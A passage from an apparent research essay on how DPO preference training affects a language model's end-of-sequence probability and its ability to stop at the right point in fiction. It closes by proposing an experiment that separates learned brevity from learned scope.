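DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, but it doesn't guarantee that the preferred text becomes more likely overall. In a small artificial example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer fell towards zero. Adding a term that directly rewards the probability of the preferred answer prevented this. For Mara's pair, such a term would keep raising the probability of ending the text after the refusal.

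*TD-DPO* (2026) gives more direct evidence about stopping, although it comes from clinical conversations about autism. The paper measured the probability that models assigned to the end-of-sequence token after a complete reference reply. This probability was lower after ordinary DPO than after supervised training alone, and there were more replies after which the model was unlikely to stop. A modified version of DPO largely restored the earlier behavior. Ordinary preference training may therefore weaken the stopping signal unintentionally, though nobody appears to have tested this in fiction.

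The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. It describes a small model trained with more than 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instructions and safety. People built the instruction pairs by hand, and the developers name length control as a typical success. But a word limit is easier to learn than a stopping point in the plot, because it doesn't depend on which events have happened.

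A test of the proposal would therefore have to distinguish learning to be brief from learning where a part should end. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the scope pairs and another on pairs with the same differences in length, where the longer text adds harmless detail instead of later events. If both copies then overrun equally rarely on new outlines, the model has learned to be brief. If the copy trained on scope pairs overruns less often at the same length and coverage, it has learned something about where a part should end.
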